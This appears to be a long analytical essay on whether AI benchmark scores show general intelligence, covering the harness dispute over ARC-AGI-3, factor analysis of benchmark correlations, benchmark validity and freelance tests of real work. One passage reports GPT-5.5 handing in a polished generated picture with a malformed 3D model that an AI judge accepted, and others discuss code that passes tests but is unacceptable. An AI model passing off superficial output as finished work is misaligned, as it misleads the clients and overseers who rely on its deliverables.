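Poetiq's system, which uses Gemini 3 Pro to check and revise its answers repeatedly, cost about $30 per puzzle, while Opus 4.5 alone cost $2.20. The two systems use different language models, so the 16-point gap between them doesn't measure how much refinement contributed. The ablation of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is better evidence of refinement's effect. In it, one round of refinement added about 13 points on ARC-AGI-1.

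#### Better general models

Making language models larger raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly, from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. Scores jumped only when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models still did poorly on the test in March 2026 if they couldn't reason this way.

General models then overtook many specialised systems. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than two hand-built refinement agents on ARC-AGI-2. The model also scored 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at about 49 cents per puzzle. Eleven months earlier, the same score had cost the o3 preview about $200 per puzzle.

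Better general models therefore seem to account for most of the rise in scores since late 2024. But the companies don't disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much of this seemingly general progress came from practice on similar puzzles.

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize originally said that its official ARC-AGI-3 scores would not use a harness, meaning that models would get no tools or advice about the games. In an experiment that shows why, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 per cent on another game. ARC Prize concluded that such software mostly adds its designers' knowledge of particular games.

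In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the software ARC Prize used to connect models to the games put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Before each move, a model reasons privately and then writes a reply. ARC Prize's software kept the reply and discarded the reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for only about 40 pictures.

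OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. General settings that any customer can use are acceptable to him, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps private reasoning and uses compaction. It tested Astra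 with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, low effort scores worse than none, possibly because a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

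TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same kind of memory settings, the gap is about 62 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the easier public games. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, so the harness matters a lot, but less than the change of model. TNW's headline goes too far, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games.

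Which score is more informative depends on the question being asked. People remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so the Provider Adapter tests a model under conditions closer to a person's. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. Anyone running an architecture search would face the same choice. The Standard harness would favour designs that take good notes, so a search using it might discard a design that needed only a better memory.

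#### Later results

The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, later reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with their harness. They compare this with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent, but the two figures probably come from different sets of games, because outside teams normally have access only to the public ones. ARC Prize keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games in advance. It has also released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

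### Adapting to novelty, or to the test

One argument that Astra's results show real progress is that it is unlikely to have memorised solutions, because ARC Prize withheld the semi-private games from developers and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games.

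Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose while developers were making language models larger, then rose sharply when models began to reason. Models of this kind later became very useful for programming. If the benchmark had rewarded only practice on puzzles, its scores would probably not have followed the shift to reasoning so closely.

On the other reading, each version became a target for developers and lost its value as a test. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model came near the top score, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. General progress in AI may explain some of this acceleration. But Opus 5 and Astra both appeared after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so their developers could have trained them on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize tries to exclude models trained this way from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the companies'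 training data.

A private benchmark offers some evidence of such preparation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same type, though the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic trained the model on. ARC Prize attributes the model's ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger reasoning.

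Both readings could be true, because a model could be very good at working out new games of a familiar type and still struggle with a new type of problem. To separate the two readings, someone would have to test models on interactive tasks whose format their developers had never seen, as Witness partly does.

The designers' choice of tasks also makes the scores hard to interpret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so ARC Prize looks for things that current models do badly and drops games that too few people can finish. A score near zero at launch partly reflects this selection, and doesn't show that AI is far behind people in general. For the same reason, a score near 100 shows that developers have closed one particular gap. ARC Prize expects this, and says that new versions are needed because the remaining gap between AI and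 people keeps changing.

That is a problem for the 2023 proposal, because the commenter expected a search to run for a year or two, several times as long as ARC-AGI-3 lasted. People also wrote each new version of ARC-AGI, as the critic said human researchers do when they exhaust a benchmark.

### Does Astra's score show general intelligence?

OpenAI presented Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 as reaching the test's ceiling. According to TNW, the company declared the AGI era based on this score. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

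In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize says that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules, a small set of actions and a definite way to win, so they don't test most of those skills. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves as subjects for its next benchmarks.

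Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The benchmark counts actions because Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs, but an employer would also care about the price.

Other critics focused on how OpenAI reported its results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call it "benchmaxxing" when evaluations are repeated under different conditions until the number improves. According to TNW, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.9 per cent, which is the best score from the six effort levels but only 1.3 points higher. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI explained such late changes more innocently, saying that companies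 are often still adjusting models and harnesses just before a launch.

OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, which these games don't measure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

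## Statistical studies of scores across many benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of task, while the test bench in the 2023 proposal would combine many. Whether a high total score would show generality depends partly on how scores on different tests relate. If models that do well on some tests nearly always do well on others, scores on a limited set of tests can help predict performance on tasks outside it. Researchers study these relationships with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores.

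### How factor analysis works

Suppose four models take four tests and get these percentage scores:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 75 | 85 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 85 | 75 | 70 |

All the tests are positively correlated. Algebra has a correlation of 0.90 with geometry, 0.62 with history and 0.52 with geography. Overall strength accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, since C and D beat A and B on every test. The contrast between mathematics and general knowledge accounts for another 19 per cent, and the last 5 per cent fits neither pattern.

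Factor analysis finds such dimensions, called factors, in tables too large to read by eye. It first rescales every test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then describes a model's score on test j as

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + e_j

Here f_1 and f_2 are the model's positions on the factors, and e_j is the part of the score specific to test j. The λs are loadings, which measure how strongly each factor is linked to the test. If the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Common variance is the variance that all the factors together account for. If the last 5 per cent in the example is specific to single tests, overall strength accounts for 76/95, or 80 per cent, of the common variance. Overall strength is a general factor because every test has a positive loading on it.

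A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how broad their abilities are. If every model in a study scored zero on a memory test, the scores would not vary, so a factor analysis would provide no information about memory. A strong general factor can therefore appear even when every model lacks an important ability.

The analysis also doesn't identify what causes the differences. Suppose A and B came out in 2024 and C and D in 2026. The general factor would then coincide with release date. It would vanish in a comparison of models from the same year, because A and B have equal averages, as do C and D, and in each pair the model that is better at algebra is worse at history.

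### General factors in language models

Four studies have looked for a general factor in language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used results from a Stanford collection of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used results from a public leaderboard of open models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a later version of that leaderboard and 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026.

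| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of common variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 74.5% of common variance |

The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different kinds of correlation and ways of extracting factors. But all four found that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others.

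The studies disagree more about what other factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu kept only one after applying a rule for counting factors, but cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. The number of factors depends on the counting rule as well as the data, so we can't tell from it how many abilities language models have.

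Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to group according to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI, but a model with that structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. The model that fitted had a general factor and a weaker factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. This result suggests caution about assessing AI with a profile of human faculties, because the categories that describe differences between people may not describe differences between machines. It is not strong evidence against such profiles, since the leaderboard's tests were not designed to separate those faculties.

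Not all benchmark pairs are highly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. However, its main analysis includes only 19 models. If about that many took both tests, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

### Twelve benchmarks in July 2026

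Zhu's study is the most useful for judging current models, and unlike most such studies, it includes tests that imitate paid work. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model with one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the benchmarks are "economic". GDPval tests professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work on a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an AI agent must use software tools and follow a company's rules while dealing with a simulated customer. The other eight benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

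All the benchmarks were positively correlated. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with random tables of the same size. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variance it explains, with each benchmark counting as one unit. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, far above the 1.79 that random numbers rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so only the first factor passed.

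If only one factor is extracted, it accounts for all of the common variance by definition. Zhu therefore extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest was, and found that it accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance.

#### Release date

Release date accounted for about half the variance in the general factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Before seeing the data, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported the 14.9-point fall as a failed prediction. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall.

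Much of the link between the general factor and release date reflects real progress, because newer models tend to have better training methods and more computing power. But a good part of the evidence for a general factor is that companies improved their models at many things over the same period, which is less informative for someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

#### Two answers about economic benchmarks

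Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't. In the structural test, Zhu removed the date trend and looked for a separate economic factor, but found none by the rule fixed in advance.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. Two other benchmarks also loaded heavily on it. One was a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which could reasonably count as economic, but the other was a test of general knowledge. The pattern therefore doesn't cleanly separate economic work from everything else.

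The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single index, the average of those eleven scores, accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. This small improvement, a reduction of 0.037 in mean squared error (interval 0.019 to 0.055), was larger than chance would explain. The three factors predicted better than the index with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

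The two tests measure different things, though Zhu presents their results as a disagreement. Three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better than one index did. So the predictive test shows that a model's scores contain more information than their average, but not that economic ability is a separate thing. The predictions were also made easier because the eleven benchmarks included some closely related to the hidden one. Zhu points out that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test.

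A method that predicts scores well overall can still be wrong about individual models. The best method accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in GDPval scores, but Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored more than one standard deviation higher than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored notably lower than predicted. A buyer who cares about professional tasks would still want to see the GDPval scores.

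### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflects model size. In his data, the number of parameters accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in the largest factor. When he removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

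Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, because it disappears from a statistical model that accounts for the AI models' size. The three largest factors in that analysis carry 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance. But Kearns had also changed the scale of the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom. With the new scale and no information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have been broken up by the change of scale rather than by accounting for size.

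A similar change of scale had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the largest factor's share from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. These shares depend so much on technical choices that none should be read as the percentage of AI ability that is general, but the positive correlations are more robust.

Kearns also tested whether his factors helped predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. On average they predicted better than an existing method, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

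### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI reduces a model's results to a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which can compare models that took different tests. The method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together. This is a form of item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

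Suppose that α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88 per cent on it and 50 per cent on the hard benchmark. The newest model scores 88 per cent on the hard benchmark. By the formula, each rise from 50 to 88 per cent corresponds to 2 units of capability, so the newest model is 4 units above the oldest, although they have no test in common. By the same formula, the newest model would score 98 per cent on the easy benchmark.

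The scale's units are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses benchmarks for coding, mathematics, agents, knowledge and writing. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method does not use dates.

A search could use such an index to reduce testing, for example by running only the hard benchmarks on its best candidates. But the index assumes that capability is a single dimension, so it can't be evidence that there is only one. It can also mislead when a model is much better at some subjects than others. If models A and B from the first example had both been tested only on geography, the index would put B far ahead, although the two are equally good on average.

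### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

A test bench also needs to cover different abilities, and benchmark names don't reliably show whether it does. Psychologists check this with two comparisons. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, which is called convergent validity, and should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

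In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to make both comparisons. They excluded eight benchmarks, either because most models scored about the same or because the results depended too much on the answer format. They grouped the other 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also predicted which questions a model would get right, using either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On an accuracy scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, reasoning tests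 differ from each other slightly more than they differ from knowledge tests.

The method can detect a real difference between abilities. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct. Desai and colleagues note that they didn't remove the general dimension before comparing the tests. If newer and larger models are better at both, the two kinds of test will look alike even if, among equally strong models, some reason better and others know more. Zhu's results hint at a distinction. After the date adjustment, the three-factor version put a test of graduate-level science questions and a test of research-level physics problems on different factors,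 although the rule for choosing the number of factors didn't support keeping three.

A benchmark's scoring method sometimes affected model rankings more than its subject did. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, rankings were more similar between tests with the same answer format than between tests of the same concept. Tests that used a language model as the judge formed a separate group. A test bench with fifty tasks and one automatic judge might therefore reward answers that fit the judge's biases on all fifty tasks.

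BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

#### How benchmark designers justify their tests

Problems like these are easier to miss because many designers don't check for them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Their main findings were:

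- 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

The standard was not high, since an argument that the design matched what users want could count as evidence. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

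Bean and colleagues give an example of how a reasonable choice of questions can distort a result. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these problems and still make mistakes with the larger numbers that come up in practice.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. This goes further than the evidence, because a benchmark can measure an ability well even if its designers never showed that it does. But someone building a test bench couldn't safely assume that a collection of published benchmarks measures the abilities named in their titles.

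### Can a finite test stand for everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the idea of a general benchmark. The title refers to a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Like the museum, a benchmark has limited space, and somebody chose what to put in it. The researchers argue that the field treats a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general systems, although each is a particular dataset with a particular point of view. They call presenting a benchmark as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" (quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, 2025), and say it misdirects task design, hides biases in the data and encourages people to misuse models.

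One possible reply is that every test is a sample. A driving test covers a few streets, and it works because people who drive well on those streets usually drive well on others. The correlations between benchmarks are similar evidence that models that score well on some benchmarks usually score well on others, and Zhu's simple index predicted most of the variation in scores on benchmarks it didn't include.

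This is a good reply only for tasks similar to those in the sample. Zhu's twelve benchmarks all use text and computers. The only candidate benchmark that tested image understanding had too few results to include in the main analysis. The correlations can't show whether a model that leads on these benchmarks could control a robot arm, which the 2023 commenter wanted the test bench to cover.

Another reply is to narrow the claim, as the commenter did by leaving some kinds of work out of the test bench. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a benchmark with a stated domain, as long as people interpret its scores as evidence about that domain. But the proposal depends on the score showing general intelligence, so its supporters would still have to argue that success in the chosen domain is enough to show it.

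### From one high score to another

The correlations make it possible to predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. If scores follow bell curves and two tests have correlation r, a model x standard deviations above average on one is expected to be r × x standard deviations above average on the other. Zhu's average of 0.79 is a correlation between rankings, but treating it as an ordinary correlation makes little difference. A model 2 standard deviations above average on one test should then be about 1.6 above average on another.

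Such models would vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.61, so 95 per cent of them would score between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average on the other test. Almost all of them would beat the average model, so the high score is quite informative.

The prediction assumes that the model got its score in the same way as the models used to calculate the correlation. That assumption would fail if its developers took an average model and tuned it to the first test alone, for example by training it on very similar questions.

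| How the model got 2 standard deviations above average on the first test | Expected result on the second test |
|---|---|
| The usual differences between models | 1.6 above average |
| Half from the usual differences and half from tuning | 0.8 above average |
| Tuning to the first test alone | Average |

The score on the first test is the same in every row, so we can't tell from it which row applies. If nine out of ten models with this score got it in the usual way and the tenth got it by tuning alone, the expected result on the second test is about 1.4. If a search is good at finding ways to tune, the share of models that got the score in the usual way could be much lower.

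Averaging scores across more tests limits the effect of tuning to one of them. With twelve tests, a gain of 2 standard deviations on a single test raises the average by only 0.17 standard deviations. But developers can also prepare for all twelve, since the leaderboard's benchmarks are public. If some companies put more effort into this than others, their models will do better on all the listed benchmarks, which will make the scores highly correlated. A high correlation among well-known tests therefore doesn't rule out tuning, and tests that the developers didn't know about are better evidence.

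### Candidates from a search

The correlations were measured among language models that resemble each other. Most are transformers, and their developers train them on similar text and use similar methods to prepare them for users. Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population, because companies release only the models that did well in internal tests and the set of models changes quickly. Candidates from a search would be a different group, and there are several reasons to expect their scores to correlate less strongly.

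The search would probably train its candidates at the same time, on the same data and with the same amount of computing power. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the differences in date and size that help produce the general factor. The search would also combine modules in unusual ways, and a module may help with only one kind of task. Language models from different companies vary less in this way.

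A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a score is the sum of general ability and strengths specific to one test, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between two tests is then

r = G / (G + S)

where G is the variance of general ability and S is the variance of the specific strengths. With G at 1, a correlation of 0.79 implies that S is about 0.27. The best of 1,000 candidates would be about 3.24 standard deviations above average on the test used for the search. The table gives the expected result of that candidate on another test, measured in standard deviations among the candidates:

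| Group of candidates | G | S | Correlation | Expected result on another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as the models on the leaderboard | 1 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| Same training date and size | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| Same training date and size, with unusual modules | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.6 |

The values of G and S in the lower two rows are guesses, but experiments have found effects in the same direction. The average correlation in Kearns's data fell by a quarter when he controlled for size alone. The image networks in Tuggener and colleagues' study ranked differently when the pictures changed, and the finalists of ASI-ARCH gained less on new tests than on the tests that had guided the search.

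The designers of a search could measure the correlation themselves instead of taking it from a leaderboard. They would train a random sample of candidates and run them on both the test bench and some tests that the search never uses. A hundred candidates would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.79. But a random sample contains few extreme designs, and extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect a weaker correlation among the designs that win the search.

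The winners therefore need to be run on the unused tests as well. With a correlation of 0.79, if a candidate scores 2 standard deviations above average on the test bench but only average on an unused test, its score on the unused test is about 2.6 standard deviations of prediction error below the score predicted from the test bench. The search may have tuned the candidate to the test bench, or the candidate may be a real specialist. Its high score would not be good evidence of general intelligence in either case.

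## Evidence from real work

Running a candidate on tests that the search never used can reveal tuning, but people designed those tests to be easy to set and grade. A harder check is to give AI systems work that somebody actually needed done. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, argue that benchmark scores keep improving while real applications are much less effective, and they blame poor construct validity. Such a gap can have at least four causes:

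- The score overstates ability. For example, a weak test may accept code that doesn't work.
- The benchmark omits an ability that the job needs. A model may write correct code but be bad at deciding what to write.
- The system is unreliable over long tasks. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 90 per cent of 10-step tasks but only 37 per cent of 100-step ones.
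- Organisations adopt the system slowly. It could do the work, but people haven't yet changed their procedures to let it.

Slow adoption would not be evidence against a system's generality, but any of the other causes would make a high score weaker evidence of general intelligence.

### Code that passes its tests

Someone who wants to change an open-source program submits a pull request, which one of the project's maintainers can accept or reject. SWE-bench Verified only requires the new code to pass automatic tests. A maintainer also cares whether other programmers can read the code and whether it breaks anything else.

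METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent to adjust for this, which turns 34 per cent into 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed those tests.

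Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. Scores still fell by roughly half when the researchers counted a change as a success if it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so unfinished details don't explain the whole gap.

The models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after comments, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, with an exception on only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI's audits found many tests that were too strict.

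Approval rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when the comparison included only the best models of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between approval rates and test scores is unknown for models of late 2026.

An earlier comparison in 2025 used 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR's own reviewers judged none of its code ready to merge. This is weaker evidence than the maintainers' verdicts because it covers only one model and so few tasks.

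METR's best-known result, now mostly of historical interest, comes from a randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools. The best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. A follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

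### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete an entire commission. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, in fields including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year:

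| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

This is a rise from about 6 projects to about 38, which is too large to be chance. But part of it may come from how the evaluators ran the agents. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend $150, use more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop, and revise its work after comments from a second AI agent. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which ranks the results, has no scores for models newer than Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

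Fable 5 scores much higher on programming benchmarks. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* gives it 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. These scores are consistent with its 15.8 per cent on the freelance projects, most of which require skills other than programming. Treating a high score on one kind of computer work as a score for computer work in general would therefore be misleading.

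Even benchmarks of paid work can give conflicting results. In 2025, human judges preferred Claude Opus 4.1's answers to a professional's in 47 per cent of cases on OpenAI's GDPval. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes much of the difference from the freelance results to GDPval's detailed instructions, since freelancers often have to work out what their clients want.

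The freelance projects in Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark also exclude work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

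#### Judging the work by computer

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. They then used it on two models that it had not seen:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
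|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge can notice the deception only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software.

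This is a serious problem for the 2023 proposal, which requires tasks that a computer can grade. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be of some use in a search. But its verdicts would be weak evidence that a system had reached human level. The ranking might also get worse during a search, because the search would favour designs that produce convincing pictures, whether or not the underlying work was good.

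### Research questions without a score

In the architecture searches described earlier, people chose the question and supplied a number to improve. Much research has no such number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that was not yet public, had it write its own paper, and asked the original authors to review the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

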